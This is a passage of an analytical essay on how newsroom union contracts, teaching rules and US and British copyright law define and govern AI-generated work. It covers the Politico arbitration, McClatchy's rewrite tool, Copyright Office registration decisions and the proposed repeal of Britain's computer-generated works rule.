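Many American newsroom contracts reserve certain tasks for people, such as interviewing sources or editing a story before publication, without defining AI output. They also often require the publisher to consult the union before it introduces an AI tool. Similar rules exist for teaching. Applying a rule that reserves tasks doesn't require measuring how much of a text came from a machine, but the rule has to describe the human job well.

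Members of the NewsGuild, the largest union of journalists in North America, have negotiated several definitions of the human job. NewsGuild (2025) reported that the Associated Press contract separates AI that helps gather material from AI that produces original content. Journalists at the Southern California News Group won human oversight of everything on their websites, and those at Inside Higher Ed can't be forced to use AI. A list of tasks reserved for humans protects only the people who do those tasks. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, reported that the newspaper had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Staff picketed anyway, because the promise did not cover copy editors or photographers.

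### The Politico arbitration

The best test of these clauses so far came at Politico, where journalists ratified their first union contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also follow Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight. The notice rule depends on a tool's effect on jobs and the oversight rule on the kind of work it does, so neither depends on how much of a text the AI wrote.

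The dispute concerned two products. "Live Summaries" covered the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, and Politico published the summaries prominently on its home page without human editing. Talking Biz News reported the union's complaint that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and that the company removed errors quietly instead of following its usual correction process. The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. The reports had headlines and cited journalists' bylined articles, but no editor checked them.

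Politico argued that the contract's editorial standards did not apply to either tool. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays Nieman Lab's account of the hearing, where Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. He also said he would not publish some of its error-filled reports as articles because they did not reflect reality. MediaPost's *Politico tool generates factual errors* quotes a further reason, that the report was "not an article".

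The company argued that the summaries did not count as newsgathering, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI arbitration victory* (2025), a technology vendor's account and a weaker source than the others. This argument has some force, because newsgathering usually means finding things out, while a summary of a televised debate restates what anyone could have watched. The argument about departments is worse, because a publisher could then escape any rule about journalism by giving the work to its engineers. In making it, the company also conceded that no journalist had reviewed the reports, which was the fact the union most needed to prove.

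On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. He found that Politico had not given notice, bargained or provided the required human oversight. Months of talks about a remedy followed. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reported that the company had agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

The arbitrator did not have to decide what counts as AI-generated, because the two sides disagreed about whether the contract applied, not who had written the text. That is a large advantage over a rule like the Hollywood screenwriters', under which the same dispute could have depended on how much of the text a person had changed. But part of his reasoning depends on the quality of the tools. He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. A publisher with a more accurate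 summariser would argue that its case is different.

The notice rule does not have this problem. A summariser that makes no mistakes threatens jobs more than one that makes many, so the duty to give notice would apply more clearly to the better tool. Clauses requiring notice of new technology are much older than generative AI, and the UC Berkeley Labor Center collects examples in *Negotiating Tech*, its inventory of union contract provisions. Such clauses can work without a definition of AI because they depend on the change to the job.

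However, a right to notice doesn't let a union block a product. American labour law requires employers with a duty to bargain to do so in good faith, but it doesn't require the two sides to agree. Politico lost its tools after skipping a step that a more careful company would take. Another publisher could announce a similar product 60 days ahead, assign an editor to it, bargain seriously and still launch it over the union's objections.

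### The rewritten story at McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns about thirty American newsrooms, uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its reporters' articles to suit different lengths, formats and audiences. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* quotes the Northwest Labor Press on how reporters at one McClatchy paper, the Tacoma News Tribune, found out about it. A reporter had written about a local man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar. A few weeks later the paper ran the tool's version, in choppier prose and without the reporter's byline.

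*The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the rewrite subtly changed whole paragraphs. Local readers could tell from the original that Buddy, the dog, lived in Gig Harbor, while the new version was aimed at the wider internet. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter and a union officer, told the magazine that nobody had informed the staff before the test appeared on their website.

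The Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild had been negotiating with McClatchy over AI since mid-2025. By January 2026, the company had accepted a provision that "generative AI shall not be employed to perform newsgathering", with interviews and public records requests as examples. The rule is clear, but the Content Scaling Agent complies with it, because a person had already found and talked to the man with the sidecar and the tool only rewrote the result.

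Another sentence in the draft covered writing. Under the union's version, any content "created by Generative AI" required human direction and editorial review before publication. McClatchy proposed to insert "substantially" before "created". The company could then argue that the sidecar story fell outside the rule, because its facts, quotations and structure came from a reporter and Claude only reworded them. The union could reply that Claude had composed most of the sentences. The wording CJR reported would not settle the dispute.

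The word "substantially" adds a threshold to a rule that had barely needed one. The union's version also leaves room for argument, since someone has to decide whether AI "created" a rewrite, but it gives a publisher much less reason to count sentences. Under that version, McClatchy would need a person to review the text unless it could show that AI had created none of it. With "substantially", a dispute over human review would become a dispute over how much of the text AI created, which these contracts otherwise avoid.

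The union also wanted to ban deepfakes, which required a separate definition. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman, told the magazine that negotiators worried about accidentally prohibiting simulations of floods or reconstructions of crime scenes. They meant to ban AI images, video and audio that a reasonable viewer might take for real recordings. McClatchy had refused the ban by then, and had also declined to put an AI ethics policy or a rule on correcting AI errors into the contract.

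With talks still difficult, journalists at four of McClatchy's Washington newspapers walked out for a day on 26 May (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). The formal ground was alleged unfair labour practices.

### Whose work it is, and what a byline means

McClatchy had the legal right to rewrite the sidecar story. American newspapers normally own what their employees write for them, so a staff reporter can't use copyright to stop a new version. It is harder to say who the author is in the ordinary sense. The reporter found the story and chose what to ask, Claude composed the new sentences, and whoever ran the tool decided that the paper needed another version. A byline traditionally covered both finding and writing a story, and the tool separates the two.

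McClatchy avoids the question in its description of the tool. On a company page that TheWrap obtained for *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, it compares the tool to a word processor or research database and points out that the tool has no byline. The comparison is weak, because a word processor doesn't turn a finished article into a different one. But McClatchy also requires a person to review the output before publication, which the engineers at Politico had not arranged.

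McClatchy deals with several regional unions, so the credit on the rewritten text depends on whether a newsroom has a union and what its contract provides, CJR reported. The Sacramento Bee's contract lets reporters withhold their names in advance from a story if they object to its use. On 1 April 2026 a manager confirmed to the union that the paper would not put reporters' bylines on the tool's output, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The newsroom behind Cleveland's Plain Dealer, which McClatchy does not own, goes further in using AI. Its reporters gather the facts and an AI "rewrite desk" writes the stories.

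| Newspaper | Credit on the AI-written text | What the reporter's name means there |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma News Tribune, sidecar story | The original reporter's byline is missing | Nothing, since the name has gone |
| Centre Daily Times, a McClatchy paper without a union | "Reporting by" the reporter, with a note of AI assistance | The reporter gathered the facts |
| Sacramento Bee | An editor or the staff, with a note of AI assistance | A name would mean that the reporter had accepted the text |
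| Cleveland's rewrite desk | Usually the reporter alone | The reporter gathered the facts and stands behind the text |

The Cleveland newsroom credits the AI alongside the reporter, as "Advance Local Express Desk", only if the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. Chris Quinn, who defends the system, told CJR that he regards AI as a tool like Excel. One reporter there acknowledged that the stories aren't exactly as she would have written them, but said the model works well if she supplies proper notes. Under this system, a byline identifies who did the reporting. Readers who assume that the named person also wrote the sentences will usually be wrong, and nothing on the page indicates otherwise.

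The Centre Daily Times credit is the most informative of the four, although "assistance" understates what the AI did, which was write the article. The credit also names reporters, whose union colleagues elsewhere have refused to have their names on the same kind of text. The Sacramento right protects a reporter's reputation, but the paper can still publish the story, and readers no longer learn who found the facts.

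A few newsroom contracts define AI output. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes the agreement with the publisher Ziff Davis, which requires a label on any content that AI has helped to "create, curate, or modify", even partly. This covers the sidecar rewrite regardless of how much of it AI wrote. It would probably also cover a home page rearranged by AI, which reporters in Tacoma complained about too. But the definition has no minimum. If an AI tool corrects one comma in an article, the company must label the article the same way as one written entirely by AI. As more editing software includes AI, nearly every page could end up with the label, and readers would learn very little from it.

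### Teaching: a title or a list of tasks

In education, the reserved job is the instructor of record, the person officially responsible for a course. In 2024 California enacted Assembly Bill 2370, which requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications for teaching. A faculty contract can use the same wording. It doesn't need to define AI, and a college can't avoid the requirement by using a better chatbot, because better performance wouldn't make the chatbot a person.

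However, the requirement protects the job title more than the work. A college could comply while an AI system wrote the lectures, answered students' questions and proposed their grades, as long as a qualified person was listed as teaching the course. The bill as first introduced would have barred colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching, and allowed it only as a tool to support them in tasks such as tutoring and assessment.

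Contract wording that lets AI support staff but not replace them states the aim well but is difficult to enforce. Suppose three lecturers each teach a section of 40 students, and the college buys a system that tutors students and marks their work. One lecturer can now handle all 120, and the college doesn't renew the other two contracts. The system supports the lecturer who remains, and every student still has a human instructor. Two people have still lost their work, but the college could say that it had only reorganised its teaching. A limit on class size would protect lecturers better than a clause against replacing them.

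Federal rules on student aid for online courses offer a more precise model. They require regular and substantive interaction between students and instructors, and count it as substantive only if the instructor does at least two activities from a list, such as direct instruction, giving feedback on coursework, answering questions about the content and leading group discussion. A contract could likewise state which of these tasks a human instructor must perform.

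### When the human job is approval

Newsroom clauses face the same difficulty when the reserved task is "review" or "oversight". McClatchy already promises human review of what its tool produces. An editor usually reviews its AI "curations", which are lists that summarise several published articles. Yet The Stranger's *The McClatchy news group is pushing AI* reports that the original writers, who know the facts best, don't typically see the lists before publication, and that outdated information and inaccuracies can slip through.

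Few of these clauses, as the unions describe them, specify how thorough a review must be. An editor who spent two minutes on each rewrite could approve 200 of them in less than seven hours, and the publisher could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every one. Better tools make such quick reviews more likely, because editors who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them, and managers have less reason to pay for the time. The European Union's exemption for reviewed text carries a similar risk, although it requires someone competent to examine the substance.

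Bans on particular tasks hold up better as AI improves. If an AI agent can one day interview a source as well as a reporter can, the clause that McClatchy accepted will still forbid it, and will protect more jobs than it does now. The clause clearly covers an agent that emails a city clerk to ask for records, but perhaps not one that reads a thousand pages of council minutes and picks out a story. It also doesn't protect writing, so a newsroom could follow Cleveland's example and have AI write every sentence while people do all the interviews. One defender of that system told CJR that it gives reporters time for deeper work, such as sitting at people's kitchen tables. That may be true for some reporters, but a ban on AI newsgathering doesn't require publishers to use the saved time that way.

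Review clauses could be much stronger if they named the reviewer and the task. A contract might require the original reporter to check a rewrite against her notes, give her the power to stop publication and count the time as part of her workload. A union could use schedules and editing records to prove whether this had happened, as it could prove at Politico that nobody had edited the summaries. Minimum staff sizes, like those the Hollywood writers have, could add further protection, since a publisher can reduce a review to a single click more easily than it can hide an unfilled job.

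## Copyright registration in the United States

American copyright law protects only the parts of a work that a person determined, so an editor doesn't become the author of an AI-written article by approving it, even if her approval satisfies a newsroom contract. The US Copyright Office applies this rule when it registers works, and since March 2023 it has required applicants to identify AI-generated material and exclude it from their claims.

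Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so nobody has to register. Registration matters mainly in disputes. American authors generally have to apply before they can sue for infringement, and if they have a certificate, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are correct. A certificate can also reassure a publisher or studio whose contract requires the author to guarantee that she owns the work.

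### The human authorship rule

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" without defining an author, and courts have consistently taken the word to mean a person. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Later courts rejected claims involving a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden. In a case about a book of revelations attributed to spiritual beings, the judges refused to protect the revelations themselves but accepted that a person could hold copyright in a creative selection and arrangement of them.

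Copyright also protects expression, not ideas. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not make a work copyrightable. A customer who describes the painting she wants and rejects nine versions before accepting the tenth has contributed ideas and effort, but the painter is the author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares prompts for AI systems to "instructions to a commissioned artist". If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the system chooses the rhymes, words and structure, so the poem has no human author. Asking for revisions doesn't change this, because the system still decides how to carry them out. An artist who edits a picture in Adobe Photoshop remains its author, but the Office examines her use of Photoshop's AI features as it would her use of any other generator.

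### What applicants have to disclose

Applicants must briefly describe what the human author contributed and exclude any AI-generated content that is more than de minimis. They don't have to list their tools or calculate percentages, and a phrase such as "some text generated by AI" is enough to describe the excluded content.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), officials used invented examples to explain how to recognise a de minimis amount of AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated part that would qualify for copyright by itself if a person had made it.

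| What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|
| Suggested names, plot points and dialogue that a novelist left out of her final draft | No disclosure |
| Checked a textbook's spelling and grammar, numbered its pages and generated a table of contents | No disclosure |
| Blurred faces and licence plates in a television episode | No disclosure |
| Removed mud from a costume in many frames after an editor had cleaned one by hand | No disclosure |
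| Supplied two rhyming lines, six or seven times, for a children's book | The author must exclude those lines |
| Drew the forest around a car and a deer that an artist had drawn | The artist must exclude the forest |
| Recreated the New York skyline and some special effects for a film | The director must exclude them |
| Translated a memoir from Japanese into English | The author can register only the Japanese text |

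The test measures how creative the AI's contribution was, so a dozen lines of verse require disclosure while a grammar check of a whole textbook does not. It should still work fairly well as tools improve. If a program that used to correct commas starts rewriting paragraphs, applicants will have to disclose its output once the new sentences are original enough, even if its maker still sells it as a grammar checker. However, applicants have to know which sentences the program wrote, and the officials acknowledged that there is no sharp line between de minimis and "appreciable" amounts.

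They also recommended registering the human version first, which avoids the question. An author who writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English can register the Spanish text without disclosing anything. Anyone who copies the English translation will also infringe the Spanish original.

The advice works less well when a chatbot rewrites a person's draft. The writer with the page about hospital waiting lists could register her draft, but the chatbot replaced most of its sentences, so someone who copied the new ones might take only her facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

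### The 2025 report

In January 2025, after reviewing more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on when copyright covers AI output. According to its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers such output only where "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". The Office saw no need for new legislation, although British law has had a special rule for computer-generated works since 1988 and Chinese courts have protected some images made from prompts.

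The report separates four ways of using AI. Assistive use, in which AI supports a person's creativity without replacing it, does not affect copyright. The examples in ArentFox Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright* include making an actor look younger and removing unwanted objects or crowds from a scene. Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* suggests that for authors this could cover brainstorming, refining a plot and help with editing. If the system makes expressive choices, the Office examines the use further.

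Prompts alone don't make the user an author. The Copyright Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025), the system included details specified in the prompt, but it also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand.

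Copyright covers a person's own work if it remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew an illustration by hand and gave it to an image generator, which produced *Rose Enigma*. The Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reported that the claim excluded what the system had added, such as the realistic nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows. Someone who starts from their own drawing can foresee much more of the result than someone who types a description.

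A person can also own a creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI output. In the report, the Office accepted that a user can control individual elements of an image with generators that regenerate only the part the user marks. It said that whether the changes are creative enough depends on the case.

In the summary of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office found that prompts alone don't provide sufficient control "[b]ased on the functioning of current generally available technology". The law requires a human author, but the finding about prompts is a judgment about the products available at the time. A better generator could make that finding wrong without any change in the law.

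That approach is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it leaves applicants without a fixed standard. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that neither the Office nor the courts had set a clear threshold for how much a human must contribute.

### Why the cheese passed

Kashtanova had tested the rules earlier with a comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*. The application did not mention that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures from what Kashtanova later described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the whole comic, then learned about the AI and asked for details. In February 2023 it decided to replace the registration with one that covered the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images on each page, but not the individual images. Kashtanova can therefore stop someone from reprinting the comic but probably not from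 selling a poster of one picture.

Jason Allen tried to register the whole of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each prompt produced four images, and he could choose one and ask for four variations on it. He then edited his favourite in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he excluded the image that Midjourney had generated. Allen refused, and the Office turned him down three times between December 2022 and September 2023.

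*A Single Piece of American Cheese* consists entirely of AI-generated material, yet the Copyright Office registered it on 30 January 2025. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, generated an image from an ordinary prompt. He then added or replaced about 35 elements by inpainting, in which the user marks an area of a picture and the system regenerates only that area. Invoke (2025) explained that it claimed copyright in the selection, coordination and arrangement of these parts but not in the parts themselves.

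The Office first refused the application for lack of human authorship. Invoke responded with a time-lapse video of the work. According to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, the Office then found "a sufficient amount of human original authorship" in how Keirsey had put the image together.

Three differences explain the results. Keirsey claimed less, because he did not claim authorship of the cheese. He also had more control, because he could change one part of the picture and keep the rest, while Allen had to accept or reject each image as a whole. Keirsey could also show what he had done. Allen would not reveal his prompts, arguing that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick, so examiners couldn't compare his instructions with the result.

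The scope of the claim probably mattered most. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Allen could likely have registered his picture if he had excluded the AI-generated image. His certificate would then have covered little more than his retouching.

Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) was sceptical about Keirsey's registration, noting that the first and final images look much alike and that the changes took about ten minutes. Copyright doesn't reward effort, which is why Allen's hundreds of prompts don't help him, so the short time shouldn't count against Keirsey. The similarity is a better objection, because a registration based on small changes protects very little. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) compares the result to a compilation, such as an anthology, whose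 editor can own the choice and order of the poems without owning any of the poems. Likewise, another artist could probably copy Keirsey's slice of cheese but not the composition around it.

### Thaler, Allen and the camera

A simpler case began in 2018, when Stephen Thaler applied to register an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, provisions that make sense only if the author is human. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

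The refusal left the appeals court's ruling in place but set no national precedent. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine created the image by itself.

Allen sued in Colorado in September 2024 and asked the court in August 2025 to rule in his favour without a trial. His main argument, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarised it, compares Midjourney to a camera. Photographers also rely on a machine, and the Supreme Court still treated the photographer Sarony as an author. Allen added that Sarony reportedly had assistants stage the scene and operate the camera, which would make him more a director than a craftsman.

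Allen also argued that chance doesn't rule out copyright. Photographers benefit from luck, and a 1951 decision suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped during a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own.

The Office replied that Sarony's choices had determined what appeared in his photograph, but Allen's prompts had not determined the image. Its lawyers showed the court twelve images that Midjourney produced from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All were green and owl-shaped, but their shapes, shades and eyes differed. A prompt for an elderly woman inside a Star Trek spaceship produced a woman who wasn't elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting. Midjourney's instructions warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office accepted that an engraver may adopt his own accident as his work, but argued that nobody can become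 the author of someone else's expression, or a machine's, by approving it.

The camera comparison shows that using a machine doesn't prevent authorship, which the Office doesn't dispute. But it doesn't entitle Allen to copyright in the whole image. Courts protect only what the photographer contributed to a photograph, and one appeals court excluded the subjects' pose and clothes and the church behind them from a photographer's copyright. Even if Midjourney were a camera, Allen would still have to separate his choices from everything else in the image, as the Office asked him to do.

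Allen's argument would be stronger with a newer generator. In a footnote, the Office stated that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which can edit an image step by step from instructions in plain English. There was no sign that his first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney handled the last one, whereas each request to a newer model can build on the existing picture. The Office also accepts that an author need not physically make the work, and cited a man who gave a printer detailed instructions for combining a set of maps. A generator that reliably followed exact instructions would begin to resemble that printer.

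Even a reliable system would have to fill in gaps, because a written description of a complex image always leaves something out. A user who corrects those details one by one determines much more than Allen could in 2022. But someone who gives an AI agent a single instruction to plan, draw and revise a picture determines less than Allen did, however good the agent is. Better tools can therefore strengthen or weaken a claim to authorship, depending on how people use them.

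The court had not ruled by 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reviewed the case. A decision might not settle the issue, since the judge could uphold the refusal solely because Allen declined to exclude the AI material. The Office argues that even if Allen won, the court could only order it to reconsider the application, not to register the work.

### Editing that fills gaps

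The category of assistive use is harder to apply than the examples suggest. The report treats using AI to remove a crowd from a shot as assistive. But if a director removes a crowd of tourists from footage of an old market square, the system has to generate whatever they were hiding, perhaps including a shop window or a doorway. If a human artist had painted a detailed shopfront there, copyright might well protect it, in which case the director would have to disclose the AI-generated version under the test from the webinar.

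Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* raises a similar objection about software that changes an actor's age. It is unclear why this software gives the user more control than other AI tools that follow directions, or why its choices are less expressive. The officials in the webinar told their hypothetical film director to exclude AI special effects, and a convincing younger face seems to be a special effect.

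The inconsistency matters little for most films, because the producers keep copyright in the rest of the film. It matters more for a still image in which the removed crowd filled half the frame, because the law depends on what the system put in the crowd's place, even if the user only meant to remove it. Applicants would be safer treating "assistive" as a description of edits that pass the de minimis test, rather than as an exemption from it.

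Repeated prompting raises the opposite problem, because the Office treats it more strictly than some very similar edits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025) calls the division between prompts and inpainting false, since inpainting also uses prompts. Edward Lee, the law professor who writes the blog, has a stake in the question because he filed a brief supporting Allen. He would ask only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, with any tool.

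Lee is right about the newer tools. Keirsey could mark an area above a woman's head and prompt the system to put cheese there. With a model that edits in conversation, he could type "put a slice of cheese on her head" and leave the rest of the image alone. He would have made the same choice about the same element, so it would be odd to count only the version with a marked area. The Office's distinction fits Allen's process better, since picking one whole image from many doesn't arrange anything within it. Allen conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

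The Office could remove much of the difficulty by asking whether each instruction changed a particular element and left the others intact. Applicants who kept their conversation logs or a recording, as Invoke did, would find this easier to prove than those who worked the same way but saved nothing.

### Missing disclosures

Examiners rely on applicants to report their use of AI, and few omissions are likely to come to light. The Office accepted the *Zarya* application at face value and learned about Midjourney only because Kashtanova announced the registration of the AI artwork on social media. It noticed Allen's omission because his prize had made national news. An undisclosed chatbot paragraph in an obscure novel would attract no such attention. Both applications predated the 2023 guidance, so they don't show how many people ignore the current rule.

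Disclosure of AI use seems to be rare. The Office had received fewer than 100 claims known to involve generative AI by June 2023, had registered hundreds of such works by January 2025, and reported thousands a year later. It examines about half a million applications a year. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, that is less than 1% of the applications over three years. Some applicants will have used AI only for spelling or ideas, which they don't need to report, but that seems unlikely to explain nearly all the rest.

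An applicant who leaves out AI material risks several penalties:

- The Office can cancel the registration if essential information was missing or looks questionable.
- A court can disregard the registration in an infringement case if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth.
- The Copyright Act provides for a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application.

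An honest mistake in an application usually does not invalidate the registration, because the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that invalidation requires that the applicant knew about the inaccuracy or was wilfully blind to it. Applicants can also correct an existing registration by filing a supplementary one. In its 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office tells people who did not disclose AI material to do this.

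A court is less certain to disregard the registration of a mixed work. A novelist who hid two AI-written chapters could argue that the Office would have registered the other twenty anyway. The opposing side could reply that the Office would have refused her claim to the whole book, as it refused Allen's. A federal court in New Mexico gave that reply some support in 2023, when it invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude another person's material.

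The threat is therefore greatest for an author who plans to enforce her copyright, because a defendant has a strong reason to look for AI use and can demand drafts and chat records during the lawsuit. An author who never sues faces little risk, and if she is caught, she may lose only protection she was never entitled to claim. Kashtanova, for example, lost the registration of the images but kept it for the text and the arrangement, which is what an accurate application would have secured.

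## Britain's 1988 rule on computer-generated works and court rulings in China

A picture made with only a prompt usually has no copyright owner in the United States, but it may have one in Britain, because Parliament passed a rule in 1988 for works without a human author. That rule has remained in place through several generations of software, so it is the longest available test of whether this kind of definition can last.

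Section 178 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". Under section 9, the author of such a text, play, piece of music or artwork is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) explains that this copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, and that the person treated as its author gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named. An ordinary author has moral rights, and copyright that lasts for life plus 70 years.

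The definition has no threshold or middle category, since a work either has a human author or doesn't. For the writer whose page about hospital waiting lists a chatbot largely rewrote, the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work mainly affects how long the copyright lasts. She is the page's author if enough of her own choices survive in it. Otherwise, she probably still owns it, because she arranged for the chatbot to write it.

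### What Parliament had in mind

Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, told Parliament that the bill "attempts to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence". The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which quotes him, explains that the rule was also meant for statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. This material was valuable and expensive to produce in the 1980s, but it was unclear whether copyright covered it.

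*Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an archival study, traces the rule to lobbyists who feared that the previous Act protected computer output only if a person directly controlled both its conception and its execution. They asked for a right like the one in sound recordings, which rewards whoever invests in a recording and requires no creativity. Parliament instead put computer output in the same category as novels and paintings and designated a substitute author, a choice that caused most of the later difficulty.

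In the House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 02 November 1988 vol 501 cc206-8* (1988), Lord Young explained that a computer-generated work has no human author "by definition" and that its legal author would often be a company. On the same day, according to Hansard's column 316, he had the word "a" removed from "by a computer" because it should not matter whether the work came from one machine or several. As a result, the definition can't be read to exclude a model because it runs on thousands of chips.

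### One pool game

British courts have hardly ever applied the rule. The main case is *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), about coin-operated pool games. Nova accused its rivals of copying the pictures on its screen, which the program assembled frame by frame as the player took shots. The judge said that if these frames were computer-generated, the programmer had made the necessary arrangements, because he had designed the balls, the table and the rules for drawing them. The player had contributed no artistic skill and had only played the game. Nova lost because its rivals had not copied enough of what copyright protects, so the outcome didn't depend on this point.

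The case leaves open whether the user of an AI system or the company behind it makes the arrangements. *Nova* seems to favour the company, while the UK government thinks the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. The two views are compatible, because a prompt normally determines what a picture is about, whereas a pool player can only move the balls around in a picture that somebody else designed. A user who types "surprise me" doesn't choose the subject, and so is closer to the pool player.

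Courts have also had little need for the rule, since they tend to treat a computer as its user's tool. In a 1985 case, a newspaper used a program to produce grids of letters for a prize competition. The judge compared the computer to a pen and held that the programmer was the author. According to *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act*, courts have kept extending ordinary copyright to highly automated output, so section 9(3) covers less and less.

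### An original work without an author

Section 9(3) protects only original works. In 1988 a British work was original if its author had not copied it and had put some skill, labour or judgment into it. European Union law later set a stricter test, which British courts adopted: the work must be the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023) that this test still applies after Brexit. A work now has to reflect its author's personality and creative choices, but section 9(3) applies only to works with no human author.

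*The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, a 2021 law article, examined how section 9(3) fits with the rest of copyright law. On the strictest reading, the two requirements contradict each other, so nothing can qualify. The government doubts that a court would accept this reading, because Parliament clearly intended the section to have some effect, but it admits that nobody knows how a court would define an original work made entirely by a machine. A court could ask whether the work would be original if a person had made it. The US Copyright Office already uses a similar question to decide which AI material applicants must disclose, so the test is at least workable, but no British court has adopted it for section 9(3).

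*THJ v Sheridan* also shows that ordinary copyright can cover automated output. The dispute concerned charts that trading software drew from changing market data and displayed to its users. The court found that the person who designed the layout had made enough choices to be the author, although those choices involved modest creativity.

### From keeping the rule to repealing it

The government has reviewed the rule twice since 2021. After the first consultation, it decided in 2022 to keep the rule because there was no evidence that it did any harm. During the second consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, evidence was still scarce, but the government preferred repeal unless somebody could show that the rule did some good.

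In its March 2026 report, the government proposed removing the protection for computer-generated works while keeping copyright for AI-assisted work. Copyright exists partly because people might not create things that others could copy for free. The government's main argument is that this incentive is less necessary now that AI can produce text and pictures in huge quantities at almost no cost. The database right, which Britain adopted in the 1990s, probably covers the weather data that concerned Parliament in 1988. The government adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without any such rule. This point is weak, because investment also depends on capital, skilled workers and computing power.

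In the online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions on the subject opposed keeping the current protection. Creative workers and their organisations sent most of the responses, many of them based on template letters, so the figure is a poor guide to general opinion. OpenAI told the consultation that repeal would not affect it because it doesn't claim copyright in its models' output. The lack of protest from AI companies is better evidence, although the businesses that publish AI output, rather than the companies that sell the tools, have the most to lose. About a third of respondents answered a question about how repeal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect. Their most common complaint was that repeal would cause confusion.

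Yuvaraj's *Submission* (2025) to the consultation argued for amending the rule to cover generative AI directly, which he considers more than a tool but not fully creative. Other respondents suggested a two-to-ten-year right similar to the one in sound recordings. This is close to what lobbyists wanted in the 1980s, and it would remove the conflict over originality because nobody would have to pretend that the work had an author. But a new right would still need a justification, and hardly anyone could show that they had relied on the 1988 rule.

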